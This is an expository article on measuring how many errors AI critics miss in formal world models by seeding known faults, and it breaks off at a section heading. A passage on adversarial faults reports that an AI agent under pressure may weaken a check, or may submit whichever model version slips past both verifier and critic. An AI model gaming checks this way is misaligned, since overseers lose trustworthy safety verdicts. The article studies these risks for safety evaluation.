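# Measuring how many errors AI critics miss in formal world models by seeding known faults

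## Formal world models, their critics and the missing list of errors

A formal world model describes how an AI system's environment responds to the system's actions, in a language with exact semantics. It can be a planning domain (a list of actions, each with its required conditions and its effects), a Markov decision process (states, actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another) or a simulator's code. Because the description has one exact meaning, a program can reason from it and can sometimes prove that a given AI system will stay within stated limits. The proof applies to the environment as the model describes it, so an error in the description can make the conclusion false even when every step of the proof is valid.

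AI systems can look for errors in a formal world model, but it is much harder to measure what share of the errors they miss. That requires a complete list of the model's errors, and no such list exists for a model in real use, because anyone who had one would correct the errors. One way around this is to put known errors into a model on purpose and count how many the AI reviewer reports.

### World model, specification and verifier

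*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the setting in which formal world models matter most. It argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, since testers may overlook a serious failure, and that developers should supply a quantitative guarantee instead. Three components produce this guarantee. The world model describes what follows from the system's actions. The specification states formally which behaviors count as safe or acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

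An appendix to the paper defines this formally. A policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing an action, given what it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because the modelers may not know the probabilities. If they do, the set has one member. A specification ψ assigns every pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding some harmful state for a year. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), which has no term for the world itself, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

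A small example shows how the parts fit together. A tank has an inlet valve that sometimes has to close, and each such occasion is called a demand. The probability of a demand on any given day is 0.1. The design under review uses valve A, which fails to close on a demand with probability 0.01. If it does, the tank overflows. The specification allows at most a 10% chance of an overflow in 100 days.

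According to this world model, the probability of an overflow on any one day is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The tank gets through a day safely with probability 0.999 and, if the days are independent, through 100 days with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. The chance of at least one overflow is therefore

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095.

That is 9.5%, the limit is 10%, and the verifier accepts valve A.

The arithmetic is right, but a small error in the model could make the verdict wrong. The design meets the specification only while the daily probability stays below about 0.00105. If the real valve fails 6% more often than the model states, the design no longer meets the specification. If it fails on 2% of demands instead of 1%, the true chance of an overflow is about 18%. The model also treats each day as independent of the last, which would be false if the valve corrodes.

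### What the proof leaves to trust

A proof that a program is correct can miss errors in the model of the world behind its specification. Smith (1985) made this point in *The Limits of Correctness*, long before anyone applied it to AI. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack because the rising moon was reflecting radar signals back to earth. Smith argued that a proof of the system's correctness would probably not have helped, because the designers' model left out the moon and the proof would only have compared the program with a specification written in terms of the same model. Smith wanted computer scientists to describe such results as relative consistency between two formal texts instead of "correctness".

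In another of Smith's examples, someone specifies a factoring program that, given a number C, must produce A and B whose product is C. The program comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification, but given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The person who wrote the specification wanted 2 and 7 and forgot to exclude 1. A formal text can therefore misstate the facts, as in the Thule example, or what its writers wanted, and a proof that relies on the text will expose neither mistake.

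AI has made this more pressing by making proofs much faster to produce. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. AI agents wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Lean, a small program that checks every step, accepted or rejected them. The team once needed about six months to verify a single layer of one algorithm. By September 2026 an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalize, implement and verify another whole algorithm. Nobody has to trust the agents' proofs, but people still have to judge whether the specification matches the published standard, whether the theorems cover the right properties, and whether the assumptions hold. Those assumptions include what is in effect a small world model, a formal account of how certain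 processor instructions behave that the team transcribed from the hardware vendors' documents.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a report on security software that AI agents wrote and proved in the language SPARK, describes a case where the specification was wrong. The agents' encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, passed its proof obligations but departed from the standard. Tests against published answers exposed the defect, which the prover could not have caught because the agent had also written the specification.

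The same shift of trust appears in the plans of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has committed £59 million to a programme, launched by Dalrymple, that aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems. Its current focus is cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Ammann wrote in the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The thesis calls for auditing tools that would help people build justified confidence in those specs and assumptions by bringing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A tool that brings out three hidden assumptions is much more useful if there were four to find than if there were forty, so judging it requires knowing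 how many there were.

Dalrymple and colleagues answered the worry that the world is too complex to model accurately by proposing to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved relative to the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 100 daily steps, that bound is about 0.905, so the uncertainty about the model would be as large as the tank's overflow risk. The formula needs a value for ε, which the proof does not help estimate.

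### Why nobody has the list

Programmers can confirm errors more easily than modelers can, because they can run the code on an input and check the output. If it differs from what everyone expected, the code has a bug. Mathematicians who write for a proof checker are in an even better position, since the checker rejects any invalid step. Both methods can still miss errors, because tests cover only a few of the possible inputs and a proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the one its author meant. But both can show that a particular error exists without relying on a reviewer's opinion.

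The corresponding check for a world model is to compare it with the world, which is slow and often ambiguous. For example, the tank produces about 110 demands on valve A in three years. If the valve fails on 1% of demands, as claimed, the operator should expect about one failure in that time. If the true rate is twice as high, the operator should expect about two. Three years of records can hardly distinguish these rates, and the specification allows a margin of only about 5%.

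*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is the classic statement of why agreement with data proves so little. Proof is possible in a purely formal system because the system is closed: its symbols mean whatever they are stipulated to mean. A model of a natural system is open, because it depends on measurements and assumptions that are never complete. A failed prediction shows that something in the model is wrong, though it may be unclear what. The model may still be wrong if the prediction succeeds, because different models can give the same output and errors can cancel. In the tank example, suppose demands really come with probability 0.2 a day and the valve fails on 0.5% of them. The daily chance of an overflow is again 0.001, even though both numbers in the model are wrong by a factor of two. No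 one could find these errors from a record of overflows alone, but they would matter as soon as someone used the model to judge a different valve.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) answers an older philosophical attack on program verification by pointing out that all models simplify and that the attack works only against someone who thinks proof allows engineers to give up testing. That seems right, and Oreskes and colleagues also granted that many varied observations make a serious flaw less probable. Data can still expose some errors in a world model, perhaps most of the large ones, but computing the share that a reviewer misses requires knowing all of them.

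Errors of intention are no easier to list. As Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization*, code can be tested against a specification, but the user is the only authority on whether the specification is right. Even experts misjudge specifications. Lahiri describes one that expert reviewers had labeled strong, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, but it did not require the result to contain all the common elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

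### Critics, recall and false alarms

A critic is an AI system that looks for errors in a world model or specification. The term comes from work on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT, which took a programming question and an answer, and pointed out supposed problems in comments attached to passages of the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues had already suggested using AI systems to critique proposed specifications.

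Recall is the share of all errors present that the critic reports:

recall = errors present that the critic reports ÷ all errors present.

The miss rate is one minus recall. A false alarm is a report of an error that does not exist. Suppose a version of the tank model contains four errors and a critic files five reports. If three of the reports each identify a different error and the other two identify none, the critic's recall is 0.75, its miss rate is 0.25, and it has raised two false alarms. Both misses and false alarms need to be counted, because a critic can reach perfect recall by objecting to every line. McAleese and colleagues found a milder trade-off, in which longer critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to include invented ones.

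Recall is harder to measure than precision. Someone who knows the tank can decide which of the five reports are false alarms without knowing what the critic missed. Calculating recall requires the missing list, because the denominator is the total number of real errors in the model. Recall is also the figure that matters most for a decision about safety. If a critic finds six real errors, roughly two remain if its recall is 0.75 and roughly fourteen if its recall is 0.3, but its output is the same in both cases.

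### Planting errors, and two objections

The proposal is to create the missing list by introducing known errors. An evaluator starts from a reference model, the version treated as correct, and makes small recorded changes to it, usually by mechanical rules such as altering a probability or deleting a condition. Each change that makes the model wrong is a seeded fault. In the tank model, a seeded fault might change the valve's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.001. The critic receives the altered text without the record of changes, and the evaluator compares the critic's reports with that record. If the evaluator seeds 40 faults across many copies and the critic reports 30 of them, its recall on seeded faults is 0.75. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reports results of this kind from tests of research claims. Two set-ups of a language-model judge detected 61.8% and 57.7% of 553 seeded faults,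 while a deterministic checker given the same evidence detected all of them.

Seeding measures how often a critic finds seeded faults, but people who rely on safety proofs want to know how often it finds the errors already in their models. There are two objections to using the first rate as an estimate of the second.

Seeded faults may differ from natural errors, the mistakes that human or AI authors make without being asked to. A mechanical rule can change a number in the tank model, but it is less likely to reproduce the reasoning of an engineer who took the demand rate from a dry year or never considered corrosion. Lahiri raises the same concern about testing specifications with altered outputs, which are informative only if they resemble the errors that people and AI systems actually make. Collecting natural errors does not solve the problem, because any collection omits the errors nobody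 has noticed, which are the ones a critic is meant to find. McAleese and colleagues tested with both bugs that contractors had inserted and bugs that reviewers had previously caught in a model's answers. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, but did not follow the natural distribution. The caught bugs were more natural but typically easier to spot, which McAleese and colleagues attributed to the fact that a person had already spotted them.

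The other objection is that some faults are adversarial, meaning that someone places them, or optimization selects them, because the critic is likely to miss them. These may resemble neither random seeded faults nor honest mistakes. McAleese and colleagues deliberately produced a mild form by asking the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors did not always follow the rule, but the bugs became noticeably subtler. Adversarial faults can also arise without malice. *The Prover Is the Judge* warns that an AI agent under pressure to pass a check will weaken the question if that is easier than improving the code. Suppose an agent drafts many versions of the tank model and submits whichever one gets valve A approved by both the verifier and the critic. This favors versions with errors the critic misses, even if the agent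 did not intend that. A critic that finds 95% of randomly seeded faults may find none of the faults that such a search selects from the other 5%.

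## How faults are seeded in a model or specification

To seed a fault, an evaluator picks a place in the reference model, changes the text there, checks that the result still parses, and records the change. The rule for making the change is called a mutation operator, and the altered copy is called a mutant. Software does most of this quickly. Finding operators whose mutants resemble modeling errors is harder, because many standard operators produce models that crash or behave exactly as before.

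### From reference model to recorded fault

The reference model may contain errors. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) open *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* with a short statistical model of a dilution assay, a method of estimating how many organisms a liquid contains, and say that the model contains a small hidden bug. An evaluator who used this model as the reference would count a critic's report of that bug as a false alarm.

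*Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) defines an operator as a function that takes a program and a location in it and, if the operator applies there, returns the program altered at that location. Deleting a precondition, for instance, applies only where an action has one. The evaluator can apply every operator wherever it fits or draw a sample. This choice affects the final recall figure. In a model with fifty numbers and five conditions, applying every operator wherever it fits produces mostly numerical faults, whether or not modelers mostly make numerical mistakes.

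*Mutation of Model Checker Specifications for Test Generation and Evaluation* (Black, Okun and Yesha, 2000) describes a program that generates mutants of inputs to SMV, a model checker, which explores every reachable state of a finite model to test whether given properties hold. The program parses the input into a tree and collects the type and range of each variable. It then goes through the tree once for each mutation operator and writes out a mutant wherever the operator fits. The type information lets it replace `busy` with `ready` where a variable allows both values, and avoid replacements that SMV would reject.

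Each mutant normally contains a single change, as Black, Okun and Yesha advised in *Mutation Operators for Specifications*. They also said that operators should model potential faults and produce only syntactically correct mutants, and that users should be able to choose which operators to apply. Single changes are also better for testing critics because two faults in the same mutant can cancel each other, as errors in the tank model's two probabilities can.

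The record of each seeded fault should contain its location, the text before and after the edit, and the consequence for the model's behavior. The consequence matters because different edits can produce the same fault. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) discusses a satellite planning domain in which one action calibrates an instrument. If no other action can do this, deleting "the instrument is calibrated" from the action's effects makes calibration impossible. Adding it to the preconditions does the same, because the action then requires its own result. In either case, a critic that reports that the satellite can never calibrate its instrument has found the fault, even if its description doesn't match the recorded edit.

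*Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties* (2019) describes a convenient way to store the original and faulty versions in one model. If the operator replaces formula A with formula B, the combined model contains "(mut and B) or (not mut and A)", where mut is a switch that a program can turn on and off to compare the versions. The evaluator has to remove the switch before a critic reads the model, because the switch shows exactly where the fault is.

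### Operators for five kinds of formal text

Most operators omit or insert an element. Belli and Hollmann concluded this for several types of graph and state machine, according to *Potential Errors and Test Assessment in Software Product Line Engineering* (2015). Replacing one element with another does both. Whether a change looks like a plausible mistake depends more on the formalism.

| Formal text | Change | Before | After |
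|---|---|---|---|
| Planning domain | Delete a precondition | `open-valve requires: power on, valve unlocked` | `open-valve requires: power on` |
| Planning domain | Delete an effect | `close-valve: adds closed, removes open` | `close-valve: adds closed` |
| Planning domain | Swap a precondition and an effect | `move requires at(from), adds at(to)` | `move requires at(to), adds at(from)` |
| State machine | Delete part of a guard | `Cruise, not too fast, brake pressed → Override` | `Cruise, brake pressed → Override` |
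| State machine | Block a transition | `Off, ignition turns on → Inactive` | `Off, ignition turns on, ignition already on → Inactive` |
| Probabilistic model | Change a probability | `fails 0.01, works 0.99` | `fails 0.03, works 0.97` |
| Probabilistic model | Change the unit of a rate | `0.1 demands per day` | `0.1 demands per hour` |
| Probabilistic model | Assume independence | `P(both valves fail) = 0.002` | `P(both valves fail) = 0.01 × 0.01` |
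| Simulator | Change a constant | `g = 9.81` | `g = 8.91` |
| Simulator | Drop a term | `level += (inflow − outflow) × dt` | `level += inflow × dt` |
| Simulator | Change the integrator | `v += a × dt; x += v × dt` | `x += v × dt; v += a × dt` |
| Specification | Move a bound | `always pressure < 100` | `always pressure <= 100` |
| Specification | Strengthen a clause | `if request, then eventually busy` | `eventually busy` |
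| Specification | Weaken a quantifier | `every reachable state is safe` | `some reachable state is safe` |

The basic operators for seeding faults in planning domains add or remove a precondition or an effect. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) asks language models to propose these same single edits as repairs. *D-VAL* (2021) presents a tool for checking whether two planning domains are functionally equivalent. The paper applies the swap in the table to Gripper, a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms. After the swap, the robot can go to a room only if it is already there.

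The state-machine rows follow a cruise-control example in *Using Model Checking to Generate Tests from Specifications* (Ammann, Black and Majurski, 1998). (Paul Ammann of George Mason University is not the Ammann quoted earlier on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.) One of their operators deletes a condition from a guard, the test that decides whether a transition may happen. Another adds a condition, which in the table's example contradicts the rest of the guard, so the car can never leave the state "Off". Faults can be seeded in large models too. In *Mutation-driven Test Case Generation Using Short-lived Concurrent Mutants* (2016), Krenn and Schlick disabled transitions and replaced operators and constants in industrial models, the largest of which described a railway station in Austria.

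In a probabilistic model, the probabilities of everything that can happen next must add up to one, so an operator that changes one of them has to adjust the others. Otherwise a critic could find the fault by adding them up, without understanding how the valves work. An operator can introduce a false assumption of independence only where the reference model has a dependence to remove. In the table, a shared cause sometimes disables two valves together, and the mutant understates the chance of this by a factor of 20. The tank model already treats days as independent, so the evaluator would first have to write a version in which the valve corrodes and days are no longer independent.

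Bartocci and colleagues seeded faults in simulators built as block diagrams in Simulink, an engineering tool. Their operators reverse a signal, hold it at a fixed value, delay it, add noise or a constant offset, turn a sum into a product, or swap neighboring entries in a lookup table. *STMutants* (2026) covers programs for industrial controllers, which might operate the tank's valve. Its seven categories of operator include wrong thresholds, faulty initial values and missing scaling steps. The integrator fault in the table is subtler because every constant is correct and no term is missing. A simulator computes acceleration at the start of each time step, then updates velocity and then position. If it updates position first, using the old velocity, a simulated spring gains energy when it shouldn't.

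The effect of a change to a specification depends on its direction. A weaker clause accepts designs that the original would have rejected, and a stronger one rejects designs that were acceptable. One of Black and colleagues' operators replaces a condition with a constant. It can change "if request, then eventually busy" to "if false, then eventually busy", which is so weak that every system satisfies it.

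Four operators applied to the tank show how much the consequences vary. In the reference model, the chance of an overflow in 100 days is 9.5%, and the verifier accepts valve A.

| Change | Before | After | Computed chance | Verdict on valve A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | demand probability 0.1 | demand probability 0.05 | 4.9% | accept |
| Missing condition | overflow if demand and valve fails | overflow if valve fails | 63% | reject |
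| Time limit | within 100 days | within 10 days | 1.0% | accept |
| Comparison | chance at most 10% | chance below 10% | 9.5% | accept |

The missing condition is the only fault that changes the verdict on valve A, and it causes an acceptable valve to be rejected. The change to the time limit is far more dangerous. A valve that fails on one demand in ten would pass the altered specification with a computed overflow risk of 9.6%, although the probability of an overflow within 100 days would be 63%. Halving the demand probability would let through a valve that fails on 2% of demands. The altered comparison matters only for a design whose risk is exactly 10%, and it is doubtful whether a critic should be penalized for missing it.

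### What specification mutation was built to measure

Much of this catalogue goes back to work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) around 2000. Black and colleagues credit earlier mutation operators for predicate calculus to Gopal and Budd, for algebraic specifications to Woodward, and for finite state machines to Fabbri and colleagues. In 1998, Ammann and colleagues added a model checker to specification mutation.

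They assumed that the specification was right and wanted to use it to generate tests for software. Their method states each transition of the state machine a second time, as a logical property, and then mutates one of the two versions. If the mutation makes the versions disagree, the model checker usually prints a sequence of states that shows the disagreement. The sequence contains inputs and expected responses, so it can serve as a test. If the model checker finds no disagreement, the tool discards the mutant. This solved an old problem with equivalent mutants, which differ from the original in text but not in behavior. No algorithm can identify all of them in ordinary programs, but a model checker can in a finite model.

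A year later, *A Specification-Based Coverage Metric to Evaluate Test Sets* (Ammann and Black, 1999) used mutants to grade existing tests. A test set kills a mutant if at least one test contradicts it. The share of mutants killed is the test set's coverage of the specification, which measures how thorough the tests are. In 2001, Ammann, Ding and Xu extended the approach to safety properties, using mutation to define the dangerous actions that a system must reject.

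Measuring a critic differs from measuring a test suite, even with the same mutants. A test kills `pressure <= 100` if it includes a moment when the pressure is exactly 100 and the correct response at that moment. A critic has to work out that the limit should exclude 100 without being given the correct response, using general knowledge or any documents that come with the altered text. A mutant that any test kills may therefore be hard for a critic to detect, or vice versa.

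The NIST researchers also assumed that people write specifications close to what they want, so tests that catch small deviations are useful. They called this the competent specifier hypothesis. It is reasonable for slips but less so for omissions like the one at Thule, where the designers were presumably competent and still left out the moon.

Researchers chose operators partly to limit the effort of testing. On a specification for a reactor's safety-injection system, with 22 formulas and five variables, Black and colleagues generated 730 mutants, which yielded only 21 distinct tests. Replacing operands and comparison signs produced all 21 tests from 202 mutants. Negating simple expressions needed only 83 mutants and reached 90.7% coverage. In a dissertation, Okun (2004) accordingly treated the selection of operators as a trade-off between effectiveness and effort. These savings do not carry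 over directly to critics, because mutants killed by the same test may look quite different, and a critic could notice some and overlook others.

Black and colleagues decided not to replace one number with another, since this could produce too many mutants. Numbers were rare in their specifications and served mostly as thresholds. Omitting these mutants is a real handicap for world models, because nearly everything that could be wrong in a model like the tank model is a number.

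### Standard operators on probabilistic programs

Jarma and colleagues tested how well general-purpose operators work on probabilistic models. They collected 59 models in PyMC, a Python-based language for such models: 29 from McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, 4 from PyMC's documentation and 26 from the benchmark collection PosteriorDB.

From the textbook they extracted 17 properties that a sound model should have and wrote an automatic test for each. One test generates data from known parameter values and checks whether the model recovers them. Another checks that the prior, the model's assumptions before it sees any data, is not concentrated on extreme outcomes. A third counts the parameters of models that sort outcomes into categories. For every property they found or made at least one model that passes and one faulty version that fails, so the tests could detect realistic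 errors. Because the tests use random sampling, they ran each of the 123 combinations of model and property 200 times, and only six gave mixed results.

They then took the 68 tests that the original models passed every time and applied all 161 operators of Cosmic Ray, a mutation tool for Python. This produced 3,797 mutants and 4,273 test runs. Most runs ended in an error before the test had checked anything. Cosmic Ray's operators make changes such as replacing division with a bitwise operation. A programmer could conceivably make that mistake in ordinary code, but it usually breaks a statistical model outright. For 141 of the operators, more than 70% of the runs ended in an error. The other 20 mostly altered comparisons and true-or-false conditions, and errors were still their most common result.

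Some mutants ran and passed the tests. Jarma and colleagues compared the distributions these mutants computed with those of the originals, or checked by hand where the property did not involve inference. None of the surviving mutations had changed the distributions significantly, so these mutants contained no error a statistician would care about, and the tests had missed nothing. Most of the 17 properties rarely or never failed on any mutant, although each had failed on a faulty model that someone had found or written.

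The operator that replaces numerical constants caused the most failed tests, 133, while the next most successful caused 11. Jarma and colleagues conclude that mutation tools for probabilistic models should alter parameter values. That seems right, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Cosmic Ray applied this operator 1,526 times, so fewer than one change in ten made a test fail. Most failures in the study came from the property that counts parameters, which fails when a mutation changes the length of a list, a much cruder mistake than taking the demand rate from a dry year.

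The experiment tested only one tool, and its operators were not designed for probabilistic models. Jarma and colleagues call for operators that widen a prior, swap one distribution for another or remove a dependence, which would at least produce models that run. Until such operators exist, evaluators should be wary of ready-made tools, because giving a critic the 3,797 mutants without running them first would mostly measure whether it detects code that crashes.

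### Rules, language models, past fixes and people

Rule-based operators are fast and repeatable. Bartocci and colleagues generated 160 mutants of two Simulink models in about five and a half minutes. The evaluator can also partly control how difficult a fault is to find, at least for numbers, since changing the valve's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.5 is easier to notice than changing it to 0.012. But the faults have limited variety. A rule can only make the changes its author thought of, and most natural errors are not a single wrong symbol.

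*LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025) uses language models to write the faults instead. It replaces one fragment of a JavaScript program at a time, such as a condition or the arguments of a function call, with the word PLACEHOLDER. It then shows a model the surrounding code and the original fragment, and asks for three buggy replacements, each with an explanation of how the behavior would change. Suggestions that do not parse, repeat the original or duplicate one another are discarded.

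On 13 software packages, Meta's CodeLlama model made 9,967 suggestions, 29% of which did not parse, and produced 6,712 mutants. StrykerJS, a rule-based tool, produced 4,969. The whole CodeLlama run cost about $3.62. But in samples of the mutants that the packages' own tests failed to detect, Tip and colleagues found that 20% of the model's were equivalent to the original code, compared with 5% of StrykerJS's. Models tended to rewrite a line in a different style without changing what it did.

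The tool's mutants are more realistic than those made by standard operators. Tip and colleagues collected 40 bugs that developers had fixed and ran the tool on the corrected code. In 10 cases it reproduced the original bug exactly, and in another 26 it produced a mutant that caused the same test failures. For 35 of the 40, the fix involved a change that standard operators do not make, such as calling a different function. The comparison somewhat favors the tool, because Tip and colleagues placed the mutations near the known fix and chose only bugs whose fixes changed at most three lines. However, the language models they used are now old, and current ones might do better.

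An evaluator has less control over the faults a language model writes. When Tip and colleagues ran a model five times on one package at its most random setting, it produced 4,200 distinct mutants, only 17 of which appeared in every run. At the least random setting, 97% appeared in every run. To compare two critics fairly, an evaluator should therefore save the mutants and test both critics on them. If the critic and the fault writer are the same model or closely related models, the seeded faults may also leave out the kinds of errors that the critic tends to miss.

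Evaluators can also derive operators from mistakes that people have made. *muPRL* (2024) derived 15 operators from 48 types of real fault in reinforcement-learning programs, in which software learns by trial and error. The tool implements only eight of them, because the rest would need custom code for every program. The faults most specific to a domain therefore take the most work to automate, though they are probably the most interesting ones in a world model.

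*What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) also weights its operators for Prolog, a logic programming language, in proportion to how often each type of bug appeared in students' work. But the generator rejects invalid mutants and tries again, which distorts the proportions. Suppose it picks two operators equally often, and 90% of the first one's mutants are valid but only 30% of the second one's. The final set will then contain three times as many faults of the first type as of the second. To keep the intended mix, the evaluator has to set a quota for each type and count only valid mutants toward it.

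Mining also needs a record of past mistakes, which is a more basic limit. A new model of a water tank has no such record, unlike popular JavaScript packages, which have years of public bug reports. The evaluator would have to borrow faults from similar models and assume that people make similar mistakes in the new one.

People who insert faults by hand can leave out a physical process, misread a source document, or make a fault as subtle as they like, which are the hardest things to do with the other methods. McAleese and colleagues used this freedom by asking contractors to aim for bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. Writing faults by hand takes time and expertise, so sets of handmade faults are usually small, and they reflect what their writers imagine to be a typical mistake. For the tank, it would make sense to generate the numerical faults by rule, since they are easy to grade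 by size, and to have experts write the structural ones, such as leaving a valve's corrosion out of the model.

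## Checking that a seeded change is an error, and whether the verifier catches it

Many edits to the reference model don't make it wrong. Counting these harmless edits as faults penalizes the critic for correctly ignoring them. Suppose 20 of 100 edits are harmless and the critic reports 60 of the other 80. Its recall is 0.75, but an evaluator who counts all 100 as faults will calculate 0.60. The evaluator also needs to know whether the verifier would have rejected the altered model anyway, because a critic adds less by finding those faults.

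### Edits that are not faults

Equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, are the plainest case of seeded changes that aren't errors. Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models*, generated 459 mutants of three models from DUCO, a company that makes ventilation systems. DUCO's tests caught 250 of them, which left 209 for someone to examine by hand. A few mutation operators produced most of the equivalent mutants. One of them takes a block that multiplies a signal by a constant and switches it from element-by-element to matrix multiplication, which makes no difference if the constant is a single number. The team's tool now checks the constant's type and skips such mutants. It still can't recognize a change that alters one block's output but doesn't affect the larger system.

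Other edits change the model's behavior in ways a careful modeler might have chosen. An engineer who estimates 0.1 demands a day on the tank's valve could write 0.104 to leave a margin. Valve A would still pass, with a computed overflow risk of 9.9%. The 0.104 is slightly wrong as a best estimate but fine as an upper bound, so the evaluator has no basis for calling the edit a fault unless the model's documentation specifies which one is intended.

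The reference model may also be wrong at the place where the evaluator edits it. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined a verified version of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in the Ethereum ecosystem agree on a shared record even if some of them are malicious. The proof relied on a formal description of what a malicious computer can do, which is in effect a small world model. This description wrongly prevented attackers from copying certain signatures out of some types of message. When the team removed the restriction, the safety proof failed, and they could construct a violation of the safety property. Two other errors had made the description too permissive, and the restriction had been hiding their effect.

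Removing the restriction made the description more accurate. An evaluator who assumed the original was correct would have recorded the edit as a fault, and the verifier's rejection would have seemed to confirm that judgment.

### Testing for equivalence

Bisimulation is one exact test for finite models. Two models are bisimilar if their states can be matched so that matched states have the same labels and, for every step from either state, the other has a step that leads to another matched pair. *Model Checking* (2016) states the theorem that two models are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of CTL*, a logic for statements about what happens always, eventually or on some path. A mutant that is bisimilar to the original model therefore gives the same verdict on every CTL* specification, so the evaluator can discard it.

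Comparisons of this kind are routine for some protocol models. *Guidelines for Producing Concise LNT Models* (2026) uses them to prove that successive versions of a model of Algorand, another consensus protocol, behave identically. It also hides all but the events of interest and compares the result with a much simpler, obviously correct model. An evaluator could also hide events to avoid counting changes to internal bookkeeping as faults.

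Alternatively, a model checker can search for a trace that distinguishes the mutant from the original. *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties* does this with the combined model described earlier, in which a switch turns the mutation on and off. The model checker looks for a run with the mutation and a run without it that receive the same inputs but eventually produce different outputs. In one example, refilling a drinks machine should add two units of water, but the mutant adds only one. Refilling the machine and requesting two drinks exposes the difference. If an exhaustive search finds no such pair of runs, the mutant is provably equivalent to the original.

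On average, 33% of mutants were equivalent across 16 hardware designs and 35% across 76 SMV models, but the share for individual models ranged from none to all or nearly all. An evaluator who skips checking for equivalence could therefore grade a critic on a set in which a third of the seeded changes are not errors.

The search can take a long time, and it reached a one-hour limit on about 10% of the hardware mutants and 4% of the SMV mutants. For a model of a car alarm, the team had to limit the search to the first 100 steps. That can reveal a difference but can't prove there isn't one, and it left 38% of the mutants undecided. An earlier version of the test generator that Krenn and Schlick describe spent 60% of its computing time on equivalent mutants. *Towards Symbolic Model-Based Mutation Testing* (2012) uses a constraint solver to look for a reachable difference, because listing every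 state of a complex model takes a great deal of memory and time. Better solvers help, but they can't always determine whether two simulators written in general-purpose code are equivalent, and running the simulators can only show that they differ.

*Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties* counts a mutant as equivalent if it never does anything the original couldn't do. For example, if the original drinks machine may serve either coffee or tea, a mutant that always serves coffee is equivalent. This definition makes sense for a product, but a world model has to include everything the environment might do. Suppose the reference model allows a valve to either close or stick, but in the mutant the valve always closes. The mutant would count as equivalent even though it leaves out sticking, the event that the safety proof is about. For world models, the comparison must therefore also check whether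 the original can do anything the mutant can't.

Requiring probabilities to be equal causes the opposite problem. It treats 0.01 and 0.010001 as different, even though the difference is too small to matter to an engineer. The evaluator therefore needs the verdict test below, which measures whether a difference has consequences.

### A language model as the equivalence detector

Where exact methods fail, an evaluator can ask a language model whether two versions behave the same. Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, measured how well this works in ACH, a system that writes tests to guard Meta's Android code against privacy bugs. ACH prompts Llama 3.1 70B to put a privacy bug into a piece of code, then shows it both versions and asks whether they will always do exactly the same thing. If the answer is no, ACH asks for a test that fails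 only on the buggy version.

ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. A quarter of these mutants were identical to the original text. To grade the equivalence detector, the team examined 381 mutants by hand. If "unsure" counts as "equivalent", 79% of the mutants the detector flagged were equivalent (precision 0.79), and it missed 72 of the 137 equivalent mutants (recall 0.47).

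Simple text processing raised the detector's precision to 0.95 and its recall to 0.96. ACH now removes mutants that are identical to the original and strips any comments the bug-writing prompt produced. Those comments had caused most of the misses, because in many mutants the language model had changed no code and had only inserted a comment announcing a bug. With the comments removed, the detector missed eight equivalent mutants.

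Foster and colleagues say these figures don't show that the detector is excellent at judging equivalence. For most of the mutants, it was obvious whether the code's behavior had changed, and the human assessor had to think longer about only 10 of the 381. The researchers also counted any change to the program's local state as a difference, even if it never affected an output. Rule-made edits to a formal world model contain no such giveaway comments, and many have effects that appear only several steps later, so the uncorrected figures may better indicate what an evaluator should expect.

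A missed equivalent mutant distorts the result of a test of critics, whereas at Meta it only wastes computing time, because engineers see the finished tests and not the mutants. Suppose an evaluator starts with 300 mutants, 100 of them equivalent, and filters them with a detector that has a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. The detector removes 47 equivalent mutants and 12 or 13 genuine faults. About 240 mutants remain, 53 of them equivalent, so a critic that found every remaining fault would score 78%.

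The discarded faults may matter even if there are few of them. If the detector and the critic are similar language models, the critic would probably also miss the faults that the detector misclassifies as harmless edits. Removing those faults makes the test easier where the critic is weak. An evaluator can limit this by having a person check a sample of the discarded edits.

### The verdict test

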